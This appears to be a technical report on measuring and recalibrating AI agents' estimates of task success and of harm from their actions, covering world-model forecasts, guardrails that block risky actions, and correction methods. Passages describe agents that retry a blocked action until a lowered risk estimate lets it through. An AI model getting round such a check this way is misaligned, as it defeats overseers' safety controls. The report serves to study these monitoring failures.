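Suppose a model accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 90% of the unsolvable ones, for a profit of 2.5 cents per contract. If it keeps the same ranking but raises the confidence it requires, it might accept 65% of the solvable contracts and 35% of the unsolvable ones, and earn 15 cents per contract. Its estimates already contained the information it needed to earn more, but its threshold was too low given how inflated they were.

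Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions matched their estimates. Each model accepted contracts above a roughly fixed level of confidence and declined those below it, so the losses came from errors in the estimates. The decisions may have matched partly because the model wrote the estimate and the decision in the same reply. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, agents carried out tasks they had rated as almost certainly harmful.

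The contracts are an unusually clean test because they include no borderline cases. Every model in the original group could solve the same half of the problems and failed the other half. An agent with a harm rate of 0.1% would almost never see a failure in nine actions, so it couldn't learn from experience in the same way.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 long software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, making up to 70 tool calls per task and estimating their chance of success after each call. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence rose slowly even on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The four reasoning models, which were allowed to reason this time, did no better than the others.

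Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite drift, with Claude's confidence falling to 17% late in the task. They took estimates from a second agent reading the unfinished work, whereas Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. That might explain the difference, but the models and tasks also differed. A developer therefore can't predict which way an agent's harm estimates will drift and needs to check them at several points in a run.

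### Moving a calibrator to new tasks

A developer can also fit a separate calibrator on one kind of task and use it on another. Zhang and colleagues built theirs from the probabilities an agent gave to its words during a run. They summarized these probabilities in up to 48 numbers, such as how much confidence varied within a step and changed between steps, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the final answer is right. The calibrator needs the finished run, so it can't warn of a harmful action in advance.

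They then applied calibrators fitted on one set of questions to another. The table compares each with one fitted on the target set.

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE (fitted on target) | AUROC (fitted on target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA, questions combining several facts | 0.070 (0.082) | 0.732 (0.729) |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 (0.102) | 0.629 (0.706) |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice exam questions | MATH500, competition mathematics | 0.081 (0.048) | 0.792 (0.816) |
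| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 (0.031) | 0.645 (0.644) |
| Seven question sets | GAIA, tasks that need planning and tools | 0.118 (0.142) | 0.647 (0.686) |

Moving a calibrator from one set of factual questions to a similar one did not worsen its calibration. Moving it to Humanity's Last Exam left the ranking of answers unchanged but raised the expected calibration error (ECE) sixteenfold. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how the agent reasons on the two sets. A change in how often the agent is right is a simpler explanation, since it would shift every estimate without changing the ranking. The calibrator fitted on Humanity's Last Exam itself had a Brier score of 0.090 there, the same as a constant forecast of 10% would get if the agent were right 10% of the time. A calibrator fitted on easier questions would predict a much higher success rate.

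The last row shows the General Agent Calibrator, which Zhang and colleagues fitted on all seven question sets and tested on GAIA without further fitting. It had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared, and calibrators fitted on a single question set did much worse (ECEs of 0.255 and 0.258). They describe the General Agent Calibrator as a possible universal reliability layer for agents.

The calibrator fitted on GAIA had a better AUROC than the general calibrator and a better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245). Answering 50% to every task would give a Brier score of 0.25, so the general calibrator's estimates contained little information about which runs would succeed. Fitting on varied tasks seems to help with the average level of confidence, but this result gives little reason to rely on the estimates to pick out bad runs.

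### Moving a calibrator to a new agent

The agent can change while the tasks stay the same, as when a developer replaces the underlying model. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a predictor that reads the start of a coding agent's run and stops the run once it is 95% confident of success or failure. The predictor isn't part of the agent, so this is a test of a scored estimate of success. Using 4,989 runs on SWE-bench Verified from ten agents, Cao tested the predictor on each agent after training it on the other nine.

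When the predictor forecast success, its confidence averaged 96.6%, about 2 points above the actual success rate. When it forecast failure, it was about 11 points too confident. Its success forecasts were least accurate for GPT-5 mini, where only 78% of 235 were right.

Base rates explain part of this. The predictor's success calls were wrong more often for agents that solved fewer tasks (rank correlation −0.79). Cao adjusted the predictor's confidence for each agent's true success rate, using the odds formula above. This cut the overall gap for failure calls from 11 points to 4, but left GPT-5 mini's success calls 14 points too confident and Claude Opus 4.6's failure calls 11 points too confident. The adjustment also requires a new agent's success rate, which is unknown until the agent has attempted some labelled tasks.

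To check whether the predictor transferred badly in general, Cao trained it on eight agents at a time and compared its errors on the other two. The median difference was 1.8 points for success calls and 3.9 for failure calls, both under the 5-point limit Cao had set in advance. But the errors for GPT-5 mini and Opus 4.6, which an average over all ten agents would have hidden, persisted whichever agents Cao trained on and whichever half of the tasks he used.

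Neither error clearly recurred on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, but the data were limited. The predictor never confidently predicted success for GPT-5 mini. For Opus 4.6 it made 45 failure predictions, with a gap of 6 points (confidence interval −11 to +26). A harm classifier might likewise work for most new agents and fail badly for one, so a developer should recheck it after changing the model.

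### Two cases in which calibration carried over

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, only on mathematics problems. Each answer scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the reward was this score minus the squared difference between it and the model's stated confidence. They then tested the model on SimpleQA without further training.

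| On SimpleQA | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Smoothed ECE | 0.821 | 0.459 |
| Brier score | 0.762 | 0.341 |
| AUROC | 0.561 | 0.704 |

Smoothed ECE, unlike standard ECE, doesn't depend on how researchers group the estimates. Lowering all the model's confidence estimates would have improved the ECE but not the AUROC. The model therefore also got better at recognizing which of its factual answers were doubtful, although it had trained only on mathematics.

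The model was still badly calibrated after training. A constant forecast of 5.8% would have had a Brier score of about 0.055. The figures also imply that the model gave a confidence of 50% or more to at least 43% of its wrong answers, compared with at least 85% before training. The result is better evidence that part of the skill of calibration transfers than that the skill is independent of factual knowledge, which Wu and colleagues say it proves.

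Another method takes its confidence score from a network that learns, during training, to predict the reward. On hard mathematics problems it was the best calibrated of the methods tested, with a smoothed expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.061, against 0.177 for the model's stated confidence. On SimpleQA it was much worse than stated confidence, at 0.665 against 0.459. The method that is best calibrated on the training subject may therefore not be the best calibrated elsewhere.

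The second case is *Scalable Delphi*, by Lorenz and Fritz (2026). The Delphi method collects estimates from a panel of experts, who can revise them after seeing a summary of one another's reasons. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with five copies of a language model, each with a different expert persona. In the test relevant here, the panel saw other agents' results on a set of cybersecurity tasks, then estimated one agent's success rate in a single round. Lorenz and Fritz repeated this on three benchmarks, hiding one result at a time.

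Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Their average error on a single success rate was larger, 4.5 to 6.1 points, because overestimates and underestimates in the same group cancel out in ECE. Predicting the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points, so the panels added information beyond that average.

Lorenz and Fritz then removed information to see what the estimates depended on. With the names of the agents and the benchmark hidden, the correlation between prediction and result was −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. A negative correlation is expected when a panel predicts the average of the other agents' results, because that average is slightly lower for a strong agent than for a weak one. With all the information, the correlation rose to 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the gain came from the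 agents' names, and a description of the benchmark hardly helped on its own. The panels succeeded because they could place a known agent among others with measured results.

The panelists did worse beyond the range of the results they had seen. On one benchmark, their largest errors came where the hidden agent outperformed every agent they had seen. Their ranges of plausible values contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

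The wording of the question also affected the estimates. In a replication of a human expert study on ransomware, most of the panelists misread a question about the amount paid per ransom. They multiplied that amount by the share of victims who pay, so their estimates were too low. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the quantity explicitly, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the human median.

In both cases, the model had access to real results. Wu and colleagues trained their model against an answer key, and the panels saw the measured success rates of other agents. Sonnet 3.5 also made better decisions after seeing which of its contracts had failed. The test tasks were also close in form to what the model had trained on or been shown. Wu and colleagues' model was tested on new subjects but was still rating an answer it had just written.

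The equivalent for harm would be to show a panel how often nine agents had deleted needed files and ask it to estimate the rate for a tenth. A good estimate would give the developer a base rate for that agent. But like Agent B's 20%, it would be the same for every command, so the developer couldn't use it to decide which ones to stop.

### What to use question results for

Question results are useful for narrowing the choice of models and prompts before an expensive test on actions.

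- If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones on questions about file systems and backups, it probably won't rank deletion commands well either. Nobody has tested this directly.
- Transfer worked best between similar tasks, so the questions should resemble the agent's work. For example, the evaluator could show a saved folder listing and ask whether a file has another copy.
- An evaluator can compare several ways of asking for an estimate on questions and test only the best two or three on actions. It's risky to keep only the winner, since the best method on mathematics was not the best on factual questions.

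Evaluators have to check the overall level of an agent's risk estimates on its actions, because the right level depends on how often those actions cause harm, and the estimates can be right for one agent and wrong for another. They also need actions to measure recall at a fixed false-alarm rate and any drift during a run. They should repeat these measurements whenever the model, the hosting software or the kind of work changes. Even models that have trained on tool-using tasks or can predict the specific consequences of an action need this check.

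The easiest way to check whether an agent's risk estimates are too high or too low overall is to compare their sum with the number of harmful commands. Suppose an agent's estimates for 3,000 randomly chosen commands add up to 12, so it expects about 12 to be harmful, but 24 are. If the commands are independent, a calibrated agent would see 24 or more harmful commands in only about one in 700 such tests, so this agent's estimates are almost certainly too low. The test requires labels for all 3,000 commands, and correct answers to questions can't replace those labels, however many there are.

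## Measuring forecasts of what an action will do

To estimate the risk of `rm -rf build/ tmp/ old_runs/`, an agent has to forecast what will be on the disk afterwards, then judge whether that would harm the user. Some agents use a world model for the forecast. Tests of world models check forecasts about the action itself, so they are closer to a test of harm estimates than calibration on questions or task success is.

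### Risk labels at several horizons

Zhao and colleagues tested seven prediction models on recorded runs from two simulated environments. HarnessAudit contains digital workflows, such as filing a compliance report, with rules about the tools and information the agent may use. IS-Bench contains household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. At each point in a run, the prediction model received the history, the next action, and safety rules or guidance. It then classified the action as risky or not, listed any rules the action would break, and gave an explanation.

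The models also had to predict the labels of later actions. Horizon 1 is the proposed action, horizon 2 is the action after it, and so on, up to horizon 6 in HarnessAudit and horizon 3 in IS-Bench. The correct answer at each horizon is the label of that one action in the record. The first three columns below follow an example from the paper, and the last shows what a model would need to predict to estimate harm.

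| Horizon | Action | Label | Has the leak happened by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspect an internal report | Not risky | No |
| 2 | Draft a public summary | Not risky | No |
| 3 | Publish a version with personal identifiers | Risky | Yes |
| 4 | Acknowledge the status of the publication | Not risky | Yes |

A high score at horizon 4 therefore doesn't mean that a model can predict whether a run will have done harm by its fourth action.

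Accuracy often stayed fairly stable at longer horizons, while several models' recall of risky actions dropped sharply after horizon 1. This can happen because most actions are harmless. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 actions, 50 of them risky, a model that labeled every action harmless would be 95% accurate but would identify none of the risky ones.

| | Risky actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Accuracy | Recall |
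|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 1 | 40 of 50 | 40 of 950 | 95% | 80% |
| Horizon 4 | 15 of 50 | 15 of 950 | 95% | 30% |
| Never flagging anything | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95% | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues graph each model's results without giving tables of values, but they describe some differences. Qwen3.5-27B's recall in HarnessAudit was lower at every later horizon than at horizon 1, for every combination of rules and prompting method. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate environments, had comparatively stable recall when it judged the later action directly. Some models' recall recovered at later horizons in IS-Bench.

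The most accurate method could also miss more risks. At horizon 6 with the full rules, Qwen3.5-27B had higher accuracy but lower recall when it predicted each intermediate step before judging the last one than when it was asked about the last step directly. In IS-Bench, high accuracy with weak recall was especially common when the model received general guidance, or rules extracted from other runs, instead of the task's own rules.

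Part of the drop probably comes from difficulty predicting the agent's actions rather than difficulty judging their danger. At horizon 4, the model has to guess what the agent will do three actions from now, and the label comes from a single recorded run. If the model warns of a likely leak and the agent happens to avoid it in that run, the warning counts as a false alarm.

Recall can also fall when a model is well calibrated. Suppose a model correctly estimates that an agent has a 10% chance of leaking data three actions from now. Its best yes-or-no answer is "not risky", so it will miss every such leak. A developer who was given the 10% estimate could still decide to stop the agent. Zhao and colleagues scored only the labels, so their results can't distinguish a model that would have given a sensible estimate of 10% from one that would have put the risk at zero.

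### Predicting the next state

A model can't judge the risk of a consequence it doesn't foresee. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) tests how well language models predict an environment's response to an action, such as the terminal output after a command. A judge model, GPT-5.2, compared 2,170 predictions with the real responses. It rated each prediction on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness, and the ratings were averaged to give a score from 0 to 100.

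| Model | Before world-model training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 35B, all environments | 47.7 | 56.4 |
| 35B, terminal only | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| 397B, all environments | 54.7 | 58.7 |
| 397B, terminal only | 55.3 | 57.7 |

GPT-5.4, which didn't receive this training, scored 58.3 overall, so the largest trained model was only slightly ahead.

A prediction with the right format but the wrong file contents still earns points, so a score of 58.7 doesn't mean that 58.7% of the predictions were right. The Qwen Team compared three judge models, and all three rated the predictions lowest on factual accuracy and highest on format and consistency. A harm estimate depends mostly on the facts, such as which files remain after a deletion, so the overall score probably overstates how useful the predictions would be for estimating risk.

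The Qwen Team also found that a simulation needs a detailed enough description of the starting state. In the Windows junction case, for example, no model could have predicted the damage unless someone had told it about the junctions or let it check for them.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, used a stricter measure, the share of predictions that match the real response word for word. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, Gemma-4-31B's predictions matched for 2.7% of actions without help and 56.4% with their system, WorldEvolver. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, the share rose from 7.6% to 62.0%. WorldEvolver stores what happened after each past action, shows the model the five most similar cases, and adds rules that a language model has written about earlier mistakes. It doesn't change the model's weights.

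Much of this gain may come from learning the simulators' stock phrases. On a looser measure that compares the meaning of the texts, the ALFWorld score rose only from 69.9 to 81.4.

Past experience can also lead a world model to make wrong predictions. In one ALFWorld case, WorldEvolver retrieved examples of successful pickups and predicted that "take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1" would succeed, but nothing happened. An agent that has seen a hundred harmless cleanups could similarly predict that deleting `old_runs/` is harmless, even if the directory now holds the only copy of a dataset.

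### Confidence in a forecast

Zhang and colleagues also compute a confidence for each prediction, from the probabilities the model gave to its words. If the prediction has *n* tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the confidence is their geometric mean:

confidence = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

In most settings, predictions with higher confidence were more often right, so the confidence score gives some indication of which predictions are right. But it isn't the probability that a prediction is right. If a prediction has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its confidence is 0.9, but the probability of the model writing that exact text is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

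The cutoffs that Zhang and colleagues chose show that the confidence scores differ greatly from how often the predictions are correct. WorldEvolver showed the agent only predictions with a confidence above a cutoff, which ranged from 0.999 to 0.999999 depending on the model and task. For Gemma-4-26B, one of the models with a cutoff in this range, fewer than 60% of all predictions matched the real response exactly.

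Hiding low-confidence predictions still raised task completion in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 7 percentage points. However, the confidence intervals for agents with filtered predictions overlapped with those for agents with no world model. The agent and the world model were also the same model, so the agent may already have had much of the information in the forecasts.

This confidence is about the predicted text, not about whether the action causes harm. For example, `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so a model could confidently and correctly predict empty output whether or not the user needed the deleted files.

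### When other people act too

The next state may also depend on what others do. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out at the same time. They trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 examples from human games. The model predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when it received every player's orders, and 20.8% of the time when it received only one player's.

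The second result is much higher, at 84.3 out of 100, when each army and fleet is scored separately. But a forecast that nothing will change scores 81.5, because most pieces stay where they are. As with risk labels, a high score can mostly reflect how rarely anything changes.

Errors also grew when the model built on its own predictions. After five steps, its score on individual pieces was 94.1 if it received every player's orders at each step and 55.4 if it received only one player's. This may be one reason the prediction models in Zhao and colleagues' study missed more risks when predicting further ahead, although the environments are very different.

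Deleting files in a private folder resembles the first condition, because nobody else is acting on them. The second condition is closer to an agent deleting `tmp/` on a shared server, where a colleague's program may be writing to it at the same time.

### Choosing the action that looks safest

An agent can propose several actions, estimate the risk of each and run the one with the lowest estimate. This makes the estimate of the chosen action too low, even if the agent's estimates are right on average.

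Suppose ten candidate actions each carry a true risk of 5%. The agent's estimates are centered on 5%, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Whichever action has the lowest estimate is probably the one whose risk the agent underestimated most. For *n* candidates, the expected lowest estimate is

5% − 3% × mₙ

where mₙ is the average of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws it is 1.54.

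| Candidates | Average of the lowest estimate | True risk of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 5% |

Normally distributed errors can push an estimate below zero, which no agent would report. If the agent reports 0% in those cases, the lowest of ten estimates averages about 0.9%, and harm is still more than five times as frequent as estimated.

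Comparing the average of all ten estimates with the frequency of harm wouldn't reveal the problem, because both are 5%. The bias appears only among the actions the agent chose. A test set of randomly sampled proposals can therefore show no overall error even if the agent badly underestimates the risk of the actions it runs. A reliability diagram would show the error, since actions rated at 1% would turn out harmful 5% of the time. If an agent were calibrated at every value, it would rate all ten actions at 5%, and choosing the lowest estimate would cause no bias.

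Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk does help when the true risks differ. If the true risks vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and the estimation errors have the same standard deviation, the lowest of ten estimates averages about 1.7%. The true risk of that action averages about 3.4%. Choosing it therefore removes about a third of the risk, though judging by the estimates it would appear to remove about two-thirds.

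Ni and colleagues found this pattern in Diplomacy. At each movement phase, an agent proposed several sets of orders, a trained world model predicted the board after each, and the agent played the set with the best prediction. When the model was given only the agent's own orders, the predicted gain for the chosen set grew as the agent considered more candidates, up to 32, but the actual gain did not. If the model had overestimated every candidate equally, the gap between predicted and actual gain would not have depended on the number of candidates. Its growth suggests that the agent was selecting candidates the model overestimated more than others.

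The world model also made the errors that selection depends on. When Ni and colleagues replaced the agent's orders with others that led to the same next board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a different board in 59.6% of cases. When the model was given everyone's orders, it did so in 29.4% of cases, and considering more candidates did improve the agent's results.

The trained models also overestimated how often whole plans would succeed. An agent succeeded if it ended ten phases with at least as many supply centers, the territories that players compete for, as it had at the start. It succeeded in 82.8% of games played inside the models, which also simulated its opponents. When Ni and colleagues replayed its orders under the real rules, it succeeded in 41% to 42%. Some of that drop occurred because the agent couldn't react to its opponents during the replay. An agent that played directly under the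 real rules succeeded in 65.0% of games, still below the 82.8% inside the models.

All of this concerns gains in a game, but the same mechanism would make estimates of harm too low. It would also affect an agent that revises a blocked action until the software lets it through. Suppose every version of an action has a true risk of 5%, the software blocks any version with an estimated risk of 2% or more, and the errors are as above. A single version gets through 16% of the time, but at least one of ten versions gets through 82% of the time.

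The simplest protection is to estimate the risk of the chosen action again, with new evidence such as a listing of the folder. If the errors of the two estimates are independent, the new estimate averages 5%. If the same model reads the same text again, it may repeat its mistake. The developer should also log how many candidates the agent considered and score the estimates of the chosen actions separately.

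### Whether forecasts made agents safer

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested how forecasts change what agents do. Four models acted as agents under three conditions: with no forecasts, with forecasts available on request, and with a required check before each eligible action. The required check follows the design of SafePred, a guardrail that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2026. A world model reads the safety policies and predicts the immediate result of an action and the risks that may emerge later. If the predicted risk is too high, the software blocks the action and prompts the agent to revise it.

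The table gives results for HarnessAudit. Safety and task completion are both scored from 0 to 100, and the safety score falls when the agent breaks rules about tools, resources or information.

| Agent's model | Safety, no forecasts | Safety, optional forecasts | Safety, required check | Completion, no forecasts | Completion, required check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
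| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The required check raised the safety score for every model, but it used more than six times as many tokens per task. Optional forecasts made little consistent difference. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, because Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4 in three sets of runs without forecasts. With the required check in IS-Bench, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three models.

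Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the forecasts' content mattered. When they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety gains can persist without informative forecasts. But they replaced only the explanation and kept the forecast's original risk judgment, which the software could still use to block actions.

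Reversing the judgments as well, so that the software blocked actions the world model considered safe, gave the highest safety score, 90.1, but cut completion to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 on safety this way, but only 4.7 on completion. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a higher safety score can't show that the forecasts were accurate.

In the most informative version, the software ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened, which removes most of the error in forecasting the immediate result. This version raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 without lowering completion. For Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, the scores were about the same as with ordinary forecasts (84.7 and 73.8). Better one-step forecasts may therefore help some agents a lot and others hardly at all. None of the three had a perfect safety score,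 partly because an action that passes its own check can still lead to a violation several steps later.

### Risk scores and measured harm

None of these four studies plots an agent's own harm probabilities against the harm that followed. Zhao and colleagues came close. Their world model gave actions a risk score from 0 to 1, and they recorded what happened next, but they evaluated only yes-or-no labels.

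One of their household runs shows what such a plot would test. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The software blocked the pour, and the world model recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The strip was still live, yet the world model now gave the pour a risk of 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured, and the run failed its safety check.

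One failure can't show whether 0.45 was calibrated. But the earlier block suggests that the score changed although the hazard had not, and retrying selects for estimates that are too low.

The closest plot comes from Ni and colleagues, who also trained models to forecast prices on the prediction market Polymarket. The plot compares the average predicted probability that a price would stay the same over five minutes, one hour and 24 hours with how often it did. The average prediction of a trained Qwen3-1.7B matched the observed frequency at all three horizons. GPT-6 models given only a prompt overestimated it, by more at longer horizons. If agents make the same error about harm, they will underestimate damage that takes time to appear, such as the misuse of a leaked password.

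This check compares only three averages. A model that gave every market the same probability at each horizon could pass it without predicting which prices would move. A proper test of harm estimates would need a reliability diagram for each horizon, with labels that record whether the stated harm had occurred by then. It would also need separate diagrams for the actions the agent chose and those it considered but rejected.

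## Correcting the scores after the fact

A developer can correct an agent's risk estimates by comparing past estimates with what happened. If 30% of the commands that an agent rates at 80% turn out harmful, the hosting software can change every future 80% to 30% without changing the agent. This is called recalibration, and it uses labelled cases to fit a function that maps raw estimates to observed frequencies. It doesn't require access to the model's weights, and it works on written percentages as well as token probabilities. The difficulty is finding enough harmful cases to fit the function.

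### Fitting the map and testing it

1. Divide the labelled actions into two parts. Keep all actions from one task together, or near-identical commands will end up in both.
2. On one part, find the function that brings the estimates closest to the outcomes, usually by minimizing the log loss.
3. Freeze the function, apply it to the other part, and score the corrected estimates there.

Scoring the correction function on the cases used to fit it overstates its accuracy. In the 1,000-command example, 10 of the 900 commands rated at 1% were harmful, 4 of the 80 rated at 10%, and 6 of the 20 rated at 80%. Replacing each estimate with its group's observed frequency lowers the Brier score from 0.0231 to 0.0179. On 1,000 fresh commands of the same kind, the corrected estimates' Brier score would average about 0.0184, because the three frequencies contain some chance variation. That is still lower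 than the 0.0196 for a constant 2% forecast.

With only 20 harmful commands, splitting the data in half leaves ten for fitting and ten for testing. A better plan is to divide the tasks into five parts, fit the correction on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing.

### Three maps

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every estimate by one number, the temperature T. (This isn't the sampling temperature.) With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns log-odds back into a probability, the corrected estimate is

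q′ = σ(log-odds(q) / T)

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) explains that temperature scaling with a temperature above 1 pushes all of a guard model's probabilities toward 50%. The method assumes that the estimates are too far from 50%, or too close to it, by the same factor on both sides, and that an estimate of exactly 50% is already right.

Platt scaling adds a second number, so it can also shift all the estimates up or down:

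q′ = σ(A · log-odds(q) + B)

Platt scaling assumes that the true log-odds are a linear function of the agent's log-odds, with slope A and intercept B. When A = 1/T and B = 0, it is the same as temperature scaling with temperature T.

Isotonic regression drops the straight line. It finds the function g that minimizes

Σᵢ (g(qᵢ) − Hᵢ)²

and never decreases as q rises. The result is a staircase. When a group of commands with higher estimates has a lower frequency of harm than the group below it, the method merges the two and gives both their joint frequency. Its only assumption is that a higher raw estimate never means a lower risk.

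The table shows each map fitted to all 1,000 commands.

| Agent's estimate | Observed frequency | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 5% | 10.8% | 4.7% | 5% |
| 80% | 30% | 79% | 30.5% | 30% |
| Brier score | | 0.0230 | 0.0179 | 0.0179 |

Temperature scaling barely changes the estimates, since the best T is 1.04. A T of 2 would lower the 80% estimate to 67%, but it would also raise the 1% estimate to 9%, which would predict 82 harmful commands in a group that had ten. When harm is rare, nearly all estimates are far below 50%, and temperature scaling can't lower the estimates above 50% without raising those below it. Platt scaling avoids this problem by combining a slope (A = 0.61) with a downward shift (B = −1.67).

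Some versions of Platt scaling use the probability q itself instead of its log-odds. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, σ(A·q + B), for forecasts of world events. It is a poor choice for rare harms. Estimates of 1% and 0.01% differ by less than 0.01, so unless A is very large, they will be almost the same after correction, even though one risk is a hundred times the other.

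### How much data each map needs

The precision of a correction depends much more on the number of harmful cases than on the total number of cases. If harm is rare and a group contains k harmful actions, the relative standard error of the group's harm rate is about 1/√k. Estimating the overall level of risk to within 20%, with 95% confidence, therefore takes about 96 harmful cases, or 4,800 labelled actions at a 2% base rate and 96,000 at 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues point out that such data are scarce because every labelled agent run requires model calls, tool use and a person's judgment.

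Temperature scaling needs the least data because it fits only one number, but its correction may have the wrong shape, as described above. Platt scaling can work with a few dozen harmful cases, but the fit will be imprecise. With the 20 harmful cases in the example, the 95% interval for the slope A runs from about 0.4 to 0.8. This is enough to show that the agent's estimates are too extreme, because a slope of 1 would leave their spread unchanged and the whole interval is below 1. But the corrected value for the 80% estimate could still be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

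Isotonic regression is the riskiest method when harmful cases are few, because each step of the staircase depends on only a handful of cases. *Beyond ECE* (2026) notes that the method sets the bottom step to exactly 0% if it contains only harmless cases, and the top step to exactly 100% if it contains only harmful ones. The paper tested XGBoost, a machine-learning method for tables of data, on 15 datasets. By the paper's measure, the confidence scores were risky on 11 datasets after isotonic regression, compared with six for the raw scores and three after Platt scaling.

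If 20 harmful commands went into the fit and every command has a different estimate, all commands rated below the lowest of those 20 get a corrected estimate of 0%. A new harmful command is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in a ranking with those 20, so about one in 21 will rank lowest and get 0%. With five harmful commands in the fit, it is one in six. A harmful command that gets 0% has an infinite log loss, and no threshold above zero will stop it.

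*Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), a study of cancer survival models, found that Platt scaling improved the calibration of all three models tested. Isotonic regression failed in four of five data splits, probably because it fitted noise in the small samples. With more data, isotonic regression can do better than Platt scaling. Dai and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on a validation set of 1,917 questions and tested on later ones. For Qwen3-8B's forecasts, Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.164 to 0.094, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.054. For Claude Sonnet 4, the two methods did about equally well (0.034 and 0.038, from 0.104).

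*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) includes scaling-binning among its baselines. This compromise fits a smooth curve such as Platt's, then groups the resulting scores and replaces each score with its group's average. Unlike the other methods, it has a guarantee on the ECE for a finite sample. Platt scaling on log-odds is probably the best default for an agent with 20 or 30 known harmful actions.

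### Ten harms at 1.1%

The correction lowers the 80% estimate to 30%, which is much more useful to anyone who reads the number. But the 900 commands with the lowest estimate still include ten harmful ones, and their estimate has only risen from 1% to 1.1%. No correction of this kind can separate those ten from the 890 harmless commands, because the agent gave all 900 the same estimate.

An increasing map can't change the order of the other commands either, so the AUROC stays at 0.71 and the expected recall at a 5% false-alarm rate stays at 39%. A developer who moves the threshold along with the estimates will stop the same commands as before.

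*Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) tested such corrections on agents doing simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error of the agents' confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 and the Brier score from 0.397 to 0.110. But control regret, which measures how far interventions fall short of the best ones, stayed at 0.318 even after the researchers chose new thresholds for intervening. Isotonic regression on another score, which predicts failure, raised the regret from 0.358 to 0.462 because it gave the same value to cases that the raw score had ranked differently.

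Calibrated numbers are still useful when the threshold comes from weighing how bad the harm would be against how bad the interruption would be, rather than from past results. If the software stops every action above a 20% risk, it should first convert the agent's estimate of 80% to 30% if that is how often such actions actually cause harm.

A correction can improve the ranking only if it uses more than the estimate. Dai and colleagues trained a small language model on the outcomes of past events and people's forecasts of them, giving it both the forecasting question and the first model's estimate as input. For Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742, while Platt scaling and isotonic regression left it practically unchanged. For harm, an equivalent corrector would read the command and the folder listing. It could score `build/` and `old_runs/` differently even if the agent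 had rated both at 1%, but it would need many more labelled cases than a correction with two fitted parameters. Dai and colleagues used 7,824 training questions.

### Platt scaling in *NEXUS*

*NEXUS* is the clearest published case of recalibrating a risk score for agent plans. The researchers fitted a logistic regression on 60 synthetic plans and tested it on 128 others. The regression doesn't use the agent's own risk estimate, so the results don't show how well this kind of correction works on an agent's stated probabilities.

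| | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 | 0.038 |

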